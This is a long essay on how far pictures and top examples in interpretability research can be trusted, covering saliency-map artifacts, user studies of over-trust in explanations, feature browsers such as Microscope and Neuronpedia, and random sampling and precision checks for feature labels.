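One exception comes from machine learning. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Olah and Jermyn accept that some of these maps look highly structured mainly because the photograph is, so their structure is no reason to think they reveal anything about the network.

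One method, known as gradient times input, shows how this happens. If S is the network's score for a class, such as "bird", and xᵢ is the value of pixel i, the map's value at that pixel is

mᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

The map multiplies the photograph by the gradient, and only the gradient depends on the network. Wherever xᵢ is zero, the map is zero, no matter what the network computes. The outline of a bird against a dark background would therefore still appear in the map even if the gradient were pure noise.

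*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network. Multiplying a photograph by its detected edges gave a picture strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Edges can also coincide with whatever seems relevant to the network's answer, so a map that outlines a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird" whether or not the network played any part in producing the map. The paper concludes that "visual inspection is insufficient" to distinguish methods that depend on the model from methods that don't.

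*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a more direct check from the same research, which involves randomising the network and seeing whether the map changes. Plain gradient maps changed a lot, but with gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout. The textbook calls two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, "essentially edge detectors".

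Olah and Jermyn could rule out saliency maps in 2024 partly because other researchers had run these experiments years before. Someone admiring the maps in 2017 didn't have those results and couldn't have seen the problem in the maps themselves. This is the main weakness of the signal of structure for guiding new work. Researchers can often check the first premise by looking, but checking the second requires an experiment or a good understanding of how the picture was produced.

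### Other sources of structure in feature visualizations

DeepDream does better than saliency maps on the second premise. Neither a photograph of clouds nor a penalty on noise contains eyes, so when eyes appear they must come from the network, which learned about them from its training data. The original DeepDream images also contain many dogs, probably because roughly 120 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, the standard training collection, are dog breeds. This is consistent with Olah and Jermyn's claim, which is only that the images reflect some structure inside the network, but it would count against a conclusion that neural networks in general are especially likely to produce dogs.

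Some of the structure in DeepDream images comes from the method itself. DeepDream usually works on an image at several scales in turn, which helps explain why similar shapes recur at different sizes.

A striking pattern in most feature visualizations made with simple constraints is evidence that the network contains that structure, but if the visualization used a learned prior, the prior could have supplied the structure itself. A picture can mislead even when its structure does come from the network. Geirhos and colleagues modified networks to produce misleading visualizations, and the structure in those pictures was inside the networks because the researchers had put it there.

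### Other sources of structure in text features

Structure is harder to use as a signal in a list of the passages that most activate a sparse autoencoder feature. People wrote the passages, so any complexity within one comes from its writer. The network and the autoencoder only select the passages, so an explanation has to account for why ten from a huge collection share a theme.

A shared theme can be real and still be weak evidence about the unit. In BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found themes about as often for random directions as for neurons, so the themes came from how BERT arranges sentences in general. Researchers have also obtained interpretable-looking features from language models with random weights, possibly because much of the structure comes from the text itself.

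Olah and Jermyn say that when several things interact, such as a network and a particular input, researchers must consider every possible source of a pattern, and any less interesting explanation, before treating its structure as evidence. For a labelled feature, the possible sources include the text, the model, the autoencoder and whoever wrote the label, and few captions rule out all four.

The argument that a pattern is too complex to be an accident supports the pattern's label least. A picture can be far too detailed to be an accident even when its interpretation comes entirely from the labeller. The label "nuclear weapons", for example, is just two words chosen by a person or a language model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes it as a key challenge to distinguish explanations that reflect a network's computations from "artifacts of human-imposed narratives".

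### From "something is there" to what it is

Hooke was right that cork is full of tiny compartments, but he did not know what they were. Biologists did not propose that cells are the basic units of plants and animals until the late 1830s. Hooke's drawing was excellent evidence for the compartments but very little evidence for that theory, although nobody could have reached the theory without observations like his.

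Olah and Jermyn are careful to claim no more than this for their own cases. They write of the curve-detector weights, "We could argue over interpretation, but there's clearly something there!" They claim only that the DeepDream images can't be random noise. That conclusion is safe partly because it is modest. A network that can tell a terrier from a spaniel must contain some information about dogs, and few critics of interpretability would deny that.

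Articles built around such pictures usually make broader claims. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, claims that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits that researchers can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks. The curve-detector weights are strong evidence for one circuit. To show that features are *the* fundamental unit, researchers would have to rule out other ways of dividing up a network, and the third claim needs evidence from many networks. The article labels all three claims speculative, but readers can easily forget that when they see a vivid circuit diagram.

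A striking pattern does not by itself show what a circuit does. Olah and colleagues hold that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Such predictions are a much better test of an interpretation than the intricacy of the pattern, because they can turn out wrong if the interpretation is false.

### Signs of good qualitative work

Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research", and suggest this is one reason scientists are often sceptical of it. They still want qualitative results to count as first-class evidence in a field this young.

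The essay seems to have attracted little detailed criticism. In a short and mostly friendly Hacker News discussion, a commenter called mxwsn compares its view to that of old-school biologists who distrust p-values because the best results are plain to see, and adds that modern statisticians can find this attitude "a bit maddening". Another commenter spent the first year of a doctorate trying and failing to build metrics for the interpretability of one kind of neural network, and came to appreciate qualitative indicators.

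Olah and Jermyn list two signs of good qualitative work, among others: the signal of structure itself, and a principled understanding of what one is looking at and why it makes sense to look there. Their example is a magnifying glass, which simply makes things bigger. Weights have a similar advantage because a network computes everything with them. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares them to a compiled program's instructions, which someone without the source code would have to reverse-engineer. Researchers can read the weights between two adjacent curve detectors directly, without an optimizer or learned prior. They still choose which channels to show and how to arrange them, but arranging the grids by orientation can't create the curve inside each one.

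Olah and Jermyn usually want a result to do well on at least one of their signs, and preferably more. The signal of structure seems insufficient by itself, because nobody can rule out the instrument as the source of a pattern without understanding how the instrument works. A researcher in 2017 could easily have thought that a crisp saliency map had the signal of structure. The second sign would have given better protection, since the formula for gradient times input shows that the method multiplies the gradient by the photograph, so the photograph itself contributes to the map.

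## Whether readers can judge how typical an example is

A formula can help a reader work out where the structure in a picture came from, but not how many other pictures the author looked at and left out. Premise 3 of the charge is that readers cannot tell from an article whether its pictures are wrong or its units untypical. This is often true of typicality because the article doesn't include the information needed to judge it, so even an expert cannot. Whether readers notice this gap matters more, because those who do can withhold judgement and so avoid believing more than the evidence warrants, while those who assume that the other units look much the same may believe far too much.

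### What a reader needs to know

To judge how typical an example is, a reader needs four pieces of information:

- How many units the author examined.
- How the author picked the ones shown.
- What the failures look like. A method can fail by producing an illegible picture, which its users will notice, or a clear picture of the wrong thing, which they probably won't.
- How strongly the unit was responding, compared with its usual range.

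A finished figure usually leaves out the first three. Authors sometimes supply the second in a caption by disclosing that they hand-picked the units. An article may also give a success rate in its text, as Lindsey and colleagues' does, but anyone who sees only the "rabbit" diagram will miss it. Figures are more likely to indicate the strength of the response, since authors often present dataset examples as a unit's top examples, but "top" gives only their rank, not how strongly the unit responded.

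### Cases labelled as untypical

An example may sway readers even when authors disclose that it is unusual. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett tested this in 1980 with a story about one woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told some people that she was typical of welfare recipients, told others that she was atypical, and told a control group nothing. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, which describes the story as one of welfare abuse, reports that it made people's attitudes to welfare less positive whether they were told she was typical or atypical.

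If readers of interpretability articles behave similarly, a caption admitting that a unit was hand-picked will do little good. But the experiment measured attitudes, and a person can think worse of a welfare system that allowed one abuse without believing that abuse is common. A result this old also needs to be replicated on a large scale before anyone relies on it, since the effect of brain images also seemed well established until researchers tried to replicate it that way.

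The result fits a broader pattern. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky reported that people, both naive and sophisticated, predict whatever outcome best resembles their impression of a case, with little regard for how common each outcome is. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, welcomed a systematic attempt to replicate seven of their studies. Those studies are about prediction in general, so even if all seven replicated, we still wouldn't know whether people adjust their judgment when an author discloses that an example was selected.

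Other psychologists have found that people reason well about samples in some settings. How well they reason may depend on whether the problem looks statistical. A run of coin tosses does, but a grid of pictures of dogs and cars probably doesn't, even to someone who would easily spot a biased sample in a table of survey results.

### Data scientists

In the first part of their 2020 study, *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues had 11 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company explore a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. The practitioners used a tool that charts how each fact about a person affects the prediction. The researchers had tampered with the data, for instance by changing the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

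Only four of the 11 expressed doubt about the relationship between age and income. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the practitioners caught 2.5 of six common problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but the researchers had asked them about that directly. They seem to have known what to worry about but not always to have thought of it unprompted.

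Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 practitioners and showed about half of them charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, so confidence did not depend only on seeing a chart. But both groups rated the model equally ready for use, and about two thirds of all participants gave it a high readiness rating.

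The survey also bears on whether text can correct a misleading picture. All participants had access to a tutorial that explained the charts, but only 1.9 to 5.6 per cent, depending on the chart, could accurately describe what the score on one of its axes meant. About half did not understand the score at all.

People with more machine learning experience were better at reading the charts and more sceptical of the model. The correlations between experience and scepticism were −0.17 and −0.27, which account for only about 3 and 7 per cent of the variation, though Kaur and colleagues describe them as strong. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners and lay people misused or over-trusted interpretability tools. The 2020 participants were professionals, but few would have been specialists in explaining neural networks, and the charts described a model of tabular data.

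### Explanations of wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers often argue for an interpretability method with "a few exemplar explanations". The study tested four methods with 950 crowd workers, who on average rated their machine learning experience between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a visual explanation of a model's species prediction, then judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanation. GradCAM and BagNet use heatmaps to highlight the parts of the photograph that mattered to the prediction, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches of training photographs.

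| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |

The ratio works like the likelihood ratio for the invented layer of 500 channels. If someone believes a prediction after seeing its GradCAM heatmap, the odds that the prediction is right go up by only 8 per cent. Before the task, every participant had seen one explanation of a correct prediction and one of an incorrect prediction, but a single example of a failure was evidently not enough to teach them to recognise others.

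Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports one's existing beliefs. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, because with the names hidden there would have been nothing to judge. People may have tended to answer "correct" simply because they expect AI models to be right. The experiment is good evidence that the explanations were poor at exposing errors, but it does not establish that they made people more trusting.

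*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the HIVE test, arguing that people's ratings of vague qualities are unreliable and that participants weren't shown the activation values, which the prototype models use to reach their answers. Kim and colleagues had removed most of ProtoPNet's technical detail after pilot studies, to present the explanation in digestible pieces. Both positions are reasonable, and an author designing a figure faces the same choice between showing the strength of each response and keeping the picture readable.

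### From a few cases to a whole model

Readers of an illustrated article have to generalise from a few cases to a whole network. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave a similar problem to 40 people recruited through a university and 107 crowd workers. Most participants had no practical knowledge of AI. They saw a model's predictions for 16 loan applications, with colours showing how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the predicted risk. They then had to predict what the model would do with other applications.

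Six of the eight test questions had five possible answers and two had three, so guessing would give

6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.9

correct answers on average. The university group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66. Both groups had therefore learned something, but much less than their ratings of their own understanding suggested. After exploring the explanations, the crowd workers put their understanding at 4.75 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that they thought they understood the relative importance of the different facts.

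Chromik and colleagues interpret this as an illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand a mechanism, such as a bicycle, until they have to explain it. However, explaining the model in writing and taking the test barely changed the crowd workers' ratings. Their average rating fell only when they saw their scores, from 4.63 to 3.64. Readers of an article usually don't get a score that could correct their overestimate.

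These participants also had an easier task than most readers of interpretability articles, because the researchers had chosen the 16 applications to cover a range of predictions and participants could call up more. They still overestimated their understanding, even though nobody had cherry-picked the cases. One proposed cause of the illusion is that people who can name a system's parts assume they know how it works, and illustrated interpretability articles name many parts.

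### Noticing what an explanation leaves out

A later experiment by Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, is the closest to premise 3. They showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation of models that predict disease risk. For each explanation, people judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the information needed to judge only one of them. For example, one chart showed how important each medical measurement was to the model overall, but not whether raising a measurement would raise or lower the predicted risk.

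"Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but people chose it only 1.9 times on average. They did best with counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would alter a prediction. Even then, only 39 per cent recognised that they could not judge the second statement. The published regression coefficients imply roughly 20 to 27 per cent for the other three kinds of explanation, below the 33 per cent expected from random guessing.

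People who drew an unsupported conclusion also reported more confidence than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one, although the difference was significant for only two of the four kinds of explanation.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are more likely to mislead, because people read more into them. The comparison with counterfactual explanations supports this. But only half of the participants correctly judged what the diagrams of the model's structure showed. Yet people were about as bad at recognizing what those diagrams left out as they were with the easy charts. Ease of understanding may therefore be only part of the reason explanations mislead.

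A reader who sees six clear channels and wonders whether most channels in the layer look like that faces the same kind of question, and the right answer is usually "cannot infer". This experiment reminded participants of that option every time, which an article does not do. On the other hand, the participants were crowd workers who spent about 13 minutes on the whole survey, and 79 per cent had little or no knowledge of machine learning. A 2026 successor to this work, Correll and colleagues' experiment with the bar-exam model, also tested only short judgements about individual predictions.

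### Whether specialists can discount

None of these experiments tested interpretability specialists, the readers who know illustrated articles in the field best. Specialists know that a paper's first figure usually shows its best case, because they choose their own first figures the same way. Many have also looked through units that nobody would publish. A phrase such as "existence proofs" may be enough to warn them, and it would be patronising to assume that they read a gallery as a random sample.

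Expertise doesn't guarantee that readers can judge how typical an example is, however. In Borowski and colleagues' study, experts were no better than lay people at predicting which photograph activates a unit. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, describe a similar blind spot among psychologists. Psychologists apply their knowledge of sampling more readily to the people in their experiments than to the materials. For example, a researcher who compares reactions to men and women by using one man and one woman cannot tell whether people responded to gender or to something else about those two individuals. Wells and Windschitl attribute the failure to see this problem partly to cognitive biases.

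Suppose that a specialist does remember to discount. They still have to decide by how much. In the invented layer, either 5 or 60 per cent of the 500 channels are clear, and the article shows six clear ones. A specialist who doesn't know whether the author examined 6, 20, 50, 100 or all 500 channels could give each possibility equal weight and average over them:

P(evidence | h) = Σₙ P(n) × P(at least six clear | n, h)

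h is the hypothesis about the layer and n is the number of channels examined. The answer is about 0.81 if 60 per cent of the channels are clear and 0.28 if 5 per cent are, a likelihood ratio of about 3. This is a sensible way to handle not knowing n, but the specialist would have to apply the same discount to every article that leaves it out. A ratio of 3 is about a thousand times too low for an author who examined only 20 channels, and three times too high for one who searched the whole layer. Discounting can therefore be right on average but badly wrong about particular articles, and it penalises authors with the best evidence unless they report their counts.

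The discount also depends on the weights. A specialist who assumes that authors examine either 100 channels or all 500 gets a ratio of only 1.4. Two experts could therefore carefully discount the same six pictures and still disagree about how much they show.

Researchers could easily test how well specialists do this. They could show specialists six published pictures from a layer, ask what share of its channels are equally clear, and compare the answers with ratings of a random sample of channels from that layer. If specialists' estimates were accurate on average, premise 3 would largely fail for them, at least for familiar networks.

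### Readers outside the field

A journalist has much less information for choosing those weights. Someone who assumes the six pictures in an article are the only ones the author examined will arrive at a ratio of about 3 million. Journalists may also rely on the laboratory's reputation. Even some practitioners in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted a tool because it was popular, and one reasoned that because it was publicly available, it "must be doing something right". But a journalist can call the authors and ask how many units they looked at.

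Policymakers are in a harder position because they often get the finding from a summary that leaves out the caveats. They probably also care most about reliability, and a collection of successful examples is weak evidence of that.

New researchers may know enough statistics to recognise the problem but have not yet seen many ordinary units. They can get that experience by running the method themselves, but if their first results look much less clear than the published ones, they may conclude that they have made a mistake.

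## Random samples and full browsers

Seeing the units that authors left out would help a new researcher tell a mistake from an ordinary result and give other readers a better idea of what is typical. Authors can print a random sample of units in the article, so every reader sees ordinary cases. For a single unit, they can show inputs from every level of activation, so readers can check the label. They can also publish a feature browser, a web tool for inspecting all the units in a model. A browser holds far more than an article could print, but readers see only what they open, and its designers decide what appears first.

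### The GoogLeNet appendix and Microscope

*Feature Visualization* had a browser from the start. The caption at the top refers readers to an appendix with pictures of the channels in nine layers of GoogLeNet, about 5,500 in all. Clicking on a layer's name brings up every unit in it, so in 2017 anyone could already compare the cover images with the rest of the network.

The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, however, opens with an overview of 24 labelled channels rather than those full grids. The overview shows four channels from each of six layers, including palm trees, billiard balls, sombreros and brass instruments, and covers less than half a per cent of the total. It also recommends starting with layer 4c as "likely the most rewarding layer", and a reader who stops there will probably think too well of the others. The text beside the pictures does acknowledge that some channels in layer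 4d react to unrelated things, that the turtle-shell channel in 4e also reacts to fretted instruments, and that the pictures for layer 5b are "mostly nonsensical collages". Layer 5b has 1,024 channels, nearly a fifth of those in the appendix, but none of the 24 labelled channels comes from it.

OpenAI's *Microscope*, launched in April 2020, applied the same idea to every significant layer and neuron of several well-known image models. According to InfoQ's *Open AI Microscope* (2020), the site has feature visualizations, dataset images that strongly activate each unit, and plots of each unit's responses to families of artificial images. The plots are probably the best check on a label, because the other two show only what activates the unit strongly. *200 COP in MI*, a guide to open problems in interpretability, calls the site "gorgeous" and mentions only the visualizations and the dataset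 images, which may be all that many visitors notice.

OpenAI wanted Microscope to let researchers check one another's claims quickly. OpenAI's example is a claim that channel 447 of GoogLeNet's layer 4c detects cars, and that the network builds this car detector from a wheel detector and a window detector in the previous layer. Every unit in Microscope has its own link, so a reader can look at all three within seconds and judge whether they look like detectors for cars, wheels and windows. Whether the network builds the car detector from the other two depends on the weights between them, and *200 COP in MI* lists a separate tool for those weights.

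The Next Web (2020) quotes the site's aim of providing "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison. OpenAI planned to add more models and techniques within months, but it is unclear whether the company still maintains the site. If the links to units stop working, an article that relies on them loses part of its evidence.

### Browsers for sparse autoencoders

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives readers the most explicit invitation to check its claims. It provides a page for every feature in 90 dictionaries, where a dictionary is the set of features that one training run produces. The dictionaries range from 512 to 131,072 features, and the paper recommends starting with A/1, which has 4,096. Each feature's page shows passages that activate it, the words it makes the model more or less likely to output, and how predictions change when researchers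 switch it off.

The article closely examines four features, which respond to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). Bricken and colleagues say they "cherry-picked" these four because they are easy to analyse, and tell readers to sort the browser by "random" for an unbiased sample. That is the right instruction, and giving it is a risk, since anyone can follow it and publish what they find.

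Even with a complete list of features, the share rated clear depends on which ones are counted. In A/1, 168 features were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million and were odd in other ways. Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their ratings. If 80 per cent of the remaining 3,636 features were clear and none of the excluded ones were, clear features would make up about 71 per cent of the whole dictionary.

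A random feature also differs from one a reader would typically meet in a text, because a feature that is active once in a million words is as likely to be picked as one that is active in every paragraph. Bricken and colleagues also show every feature active at each point in 25 texts. That is a small sample, but it gives a better idea of how much of an ordinary passage the features explain.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and to dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million word pieces, which leaves nearly 12 million. The article illustrates each feature with passages chosen from the 20 that activate it most. This default view is flattering, but readers can click on the feature's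 number to see a larger random sample of its activations, which is better evidence.

Random samples and full browsers show only the features a dictionary contains, so readers can't tell from either what the dictionary is missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the 34-million-feature dictionary.

### Sampling across levels of activation

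Someone who saw only the passages where the Arabic feature in A/1 is most active would think it responds almost only to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 98 per cent of the places where the feature is strongest, but only 25 per cent of those where it is barely active. Across all the places where the feature is active, the share is 81 per cent, compared with 0.13 per cent of the training text.

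To avoid this, Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. This shows readers the weak activations but can still mislead them about how common those are, because most of a feature's activations may fall in the lowest interval, which supplies only one eleventh of the sample.

Suppose that 90 per cent of a feature's activations fall in the lowest interval, where 20 per cent of passages fit the label. The other ten intervals share the remaining 10 per cent, and everything in them fits. Suppose also that activations in the lowest interval average 5 per cent of the maximum, whether or not they fit, and the others average 30 per cent. The share that fits the label then depends on how one counts:

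| How to count the passages | Share that fits the label |
|---|---|
| Each interval counts equally | (0.2 + 10) / 11 = 93% |
| Each activation counts equally | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 28% |
| Each activation counts by its strength | (0.9 × 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 30) / (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30) = 52% |

Counting by strength is reasonable because stronger activations generally affect the model's output more, which is why Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about the weakest ones. But someone monitoring a model who sees a feature activate wants to know what that activation probably means. The middle row is the relevant one for them, unless they ignore weak activations.

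*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post on the 2024 article, describes this problem in a real feature, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The critic agrees that strong activations correspond to the bridge, but points out that at the median activation the text is irrelevant to it, by Anthropic's own scoring. The critic suggests printing the fraction of activations each interval contains beside it. A reader could then convert the first row of the table into the second.

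Templeton and colleagues had already written that these features become less specific as their activations weaken, and that weak activations of this one include other monuments and tourist attractions. The critic went further by showing how much of the feature's activity the name leaves out, and warned in the post's summary that naming features after their strongest examples "gives a false sense of security".

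### Neuronpedia

Much of this browsing now happens on Neuronpedia, an open-source site that hosts results from many research groups. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Lin (2025) reported in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that by March 2025 the site covered 11 models, with more than 60 million features and related directions and 50 million written explanations. The 2026 home page offers a search over 50 million of these directions and a button that jumps to a random one. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists 8.6 million neurons in 10 models and, in 37 models, more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts that move information between words.

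A feature's page puts the label near the top. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that an OpenAI language model wrote many of these labels after seeing the features' top activations. The reader therefore sees an interpretation of the strongest examples first and then, further down, those same examples, which will naturally seem to confirm it. In a 2025 interactive article by Google PAIR, a Google research team, hovering over a feature similarly brings up its top activations for that label.

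Neuronpedia's page for one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model, shows how much the order could matter. The label is "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities". Lower down, the page lists the words whose probability the feature raises most, including "typical", "example", "sample" and the Turkish word for "example". A reader who saw this list first might well have called it a feature for giving examples. Both descriptions could be right if the feature responds to software documentation and an example tends to come next. But someone who reads the label first may never consider the other description.

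*Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* says that top examples "can be misleading", and gives this as the reason for letting users run a feature on their own text. I think this is the site's most valuable function for a sceptical reader. Unlike a grid of pictures in an article, it lets a reader spend a few minutes looking for text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, and for text that activates the feature without fitting the label.

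Readers can also use the site to make attribution graphs for any prompt. The home page example is again the Dallas prompt, this time run on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A reader could write down 30 prompts in advance, make a graph for each and count how many are informative. The result would be a useful comparison with the quarter that Lindsey and colleagues reported, but not a replication, because their figure is for Claude 3.5 Haiku. There is also no complete list of prompts to draw from at random, so the reader would have to decide what an ordinary prompt is and could easily choose ones that are too simple.

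### Thirty random features

Most readers won't inspect more than a few dozen features, but a few dozen can be enough. Suppose someone sorts a browser by "random", opens 30 features and judges 24 of them clear. The best estimate of the share of clear features is p̂ = 24/30, or 80 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

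With n = 30 and z = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, the result is about 63 to 90 per cent. This range is wide, but it rules out both the claim that only a few features are clear and the claim that nearly all are. The size of the dictionary has almost no effect on the interval's width, so 30 random features give about as precise an estimate for 12 million live features as for 4,000.

All this depends on chance having picked the 30. Many readers will click past a page that looks dull or confusing and count only the ones they stopped to read. If p is the true share of clear features, and the reader stops at every clear feature but only at a fraction s of the unclear ones, the share they record will be around

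p / (p + (1 − p)s)

If p is 50 per cent and s is one quarter, this comes to 80 per cent. The reader again reports 24 out of 30 and calculates the same interval, which now excludes the true value of 50 per cent.

Reading the label first can do just as much damage. Suppose the reader counts all 30 features, but a plausible label persuades them to call a fraction f of the unclear ones clear. The recorded share is then around

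p + (1 − p)f

which is also 80 per cent if p is 50 per cent and f is 60 per cent. I don't know what f is for feature labels, but 60 per cent isn't absurd, given that people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in Kim and colleagues' bird experiment.

The precautions take little effort. A reader can write down the rule for drawing features before opening any, and count every feature drawn. For each feature, they can cover the label, describe the feature in their own words from passages across its activation range, and then compare their description with the label. Bricken and colleagues similarly hid from their human rater whether each unit was a neuron or a feature.

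Authors could draw the random sample themselves and print all 30 features in the article, so readers would not have to click on anything. They would need to fix the draw in advance, because an author who makes several draws can keep the best one. If 60 per cent of features are clear, a single draw of 30 has less than a 2 per cent chance of containing 24 or more clear ones, but the best of 20 draws has a 29 per cent chance. Letting somebody outside the team choose the random numbers would prevent authors from picking the best draw.

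A random sample of 30 features will almost certainly miss a rare problem. If one feature in 10,000 has a misleading label that matters for safety, the sample will include one about 0.3 per cent of the time, and a reader would need to open roughly 30,000 features for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. At a minute each, reading all the live features in the largest 2024 dictionary would take one person about 98 working years. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* calls manual interpretation on this scale "infeasible".

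### Whether anyone has to look

The makers of these browsers publish many figures about their contents but very few about their use. Lin's 2025 announcement gives the number of models, features, explanations and activations, but not the number of visitors. Its closest measure of use comes from an early version of Neuronpedia, a game in which people explained neurons for a place on a leaderboard. Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. So people will look closely at units as part of a game, but these figures don't show how many readers of an article click through to the browser, or whether those who do go past the first screen.

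An unopened browser could still make an article more convincing. A link that offers every feature suggests that the authors have nothing to hide, and a reader may give them credit for that without clicking. How much credit they deserve depends on what an author with weak results would do:

P(browser | results are typical) / P(browser | results are cherry-picked)

If authors with typical results always publish a browser, and nine in ten authors with cherry-picked results do too because they expect nobody to check, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. The browser's existence is then almost no evidence that the results shown are typical. The ratio is high only if authors with cherry-picked results fear exposure, which requires somebody to check the browser and other people to hear what they found.

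A browser doesn't need many users to be useful. Most people never check a paper's data either, but they benefit from the few who do. One careful critic with 30 random features can show that a claim about typical features is badly wrong. The 2023 critics did something similar, though less systematically, when they placed images from Microscope beside the cover of *Feature Visualization*.

I find this reply convincing for claims about what is typical, but much less so for claims about particular features. If 100 critics each opened 30 random features, together they would see about half of the 4,096 in A/1, but only about one in 4,000 of the live features in the largest 2024 dictionary. A wrong label on a feature that no article mentions could go unnoticed for years.

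Corrections also have to reach the people who saw the original. The point about the median activation of the Golden Gate feature is in a forum post, so someone who reads only Anthropic's article won't see it.

The same post shows how a lack of full access limits critics. Its writer took 22 safety-related features listed for the 1-million dictionary, looked for similar ones among those listed for the 34-million dictionary, and found only seven. The writer took this as evidence that the method does not find a consistent set of features. A commenter replied that the published lists were probably incomplete. The commenter was 80 per cent confident that at least some of the missing features could be found in the larger dictionary with Anthropic's own browsing tool, but said they couldn't check without Anthropic's help.

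## Quantitative checks and comparisons with random networks

Readers with full access to a feature browser still have to judge whether each label is right, and a list of top examples can make almost any label look right. Researchers can instead count how often the label and the feature agree.

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a collection of a million, and the 20 strongest activations all concern one bridge. An article could print those 20 passages under the bridge's name, and every example would fit the label. Someone who checked the whole collection might find that the label fits only 400 of the 1,000 tokens, and that the feature is active on only half of the 800 tokens about the bridge.

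precision = 400 / 1,000 = 40%

recall = 400 / 800 = 50%

Precision is the share of the feature's activity that the label covers, and recall is the share of bridge tokens on which the feature is active. Anyone who used this feature to find mentions of the bridge would miss half of them, and most of the hits would be about something else. The feature might still be useful. If the other 600 tokens are about other bridges, a broader label would fix much of the problem.

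Bricken and colleagues could make counts like these for their Arabic feature because Arabic script has its own characters, which a simple program can recognise. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's output. The bridge feature's correlation with its label would be about √(0.4 × 0.5), or 0.45, if we ignore how strongly it responds. The DNA feature scored 0.8, the Hebrew feature 0.55 and the base64 feature only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low base64 score mostly to their program, which also picks up hexadecimal strings, a similar kind of text with its own feature. That's plausible, but a researcher could explain away almost any low score this way.

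Most features have no such program. Bricken and colleagues give the example of text about fantasy games, which people recognise easily but would struggle to define.

### Scoring labels automatically

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a more general test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Heap, Lawson and colleagues summarise the method in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). As in Chiaburu and colleagues' test on images, a language model labels a neuron from examples, and a model then predicts the neuron's activity from the label alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

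Predicting every value takes a lot of compute, so later researchers turned the test into yes-or-no questions. In "detection", a model reads several passages and picks out the ones that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature.

The score depends heavily on which passages go into the test. Suppose the bridge label faces equal numbers of active and inactive tokens. If the active ones are the top 20, the label gets all of them right. It also gets nearly all the inactive ones right, since a random token is almost never about the bridge, so the score is close to 100 per cent. If the active tokens are instead a random sample of the 1,000, the label fits only 40 per cent of them:

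accuracy = (0.40 + 0.9996) / 2 ≈ 70%

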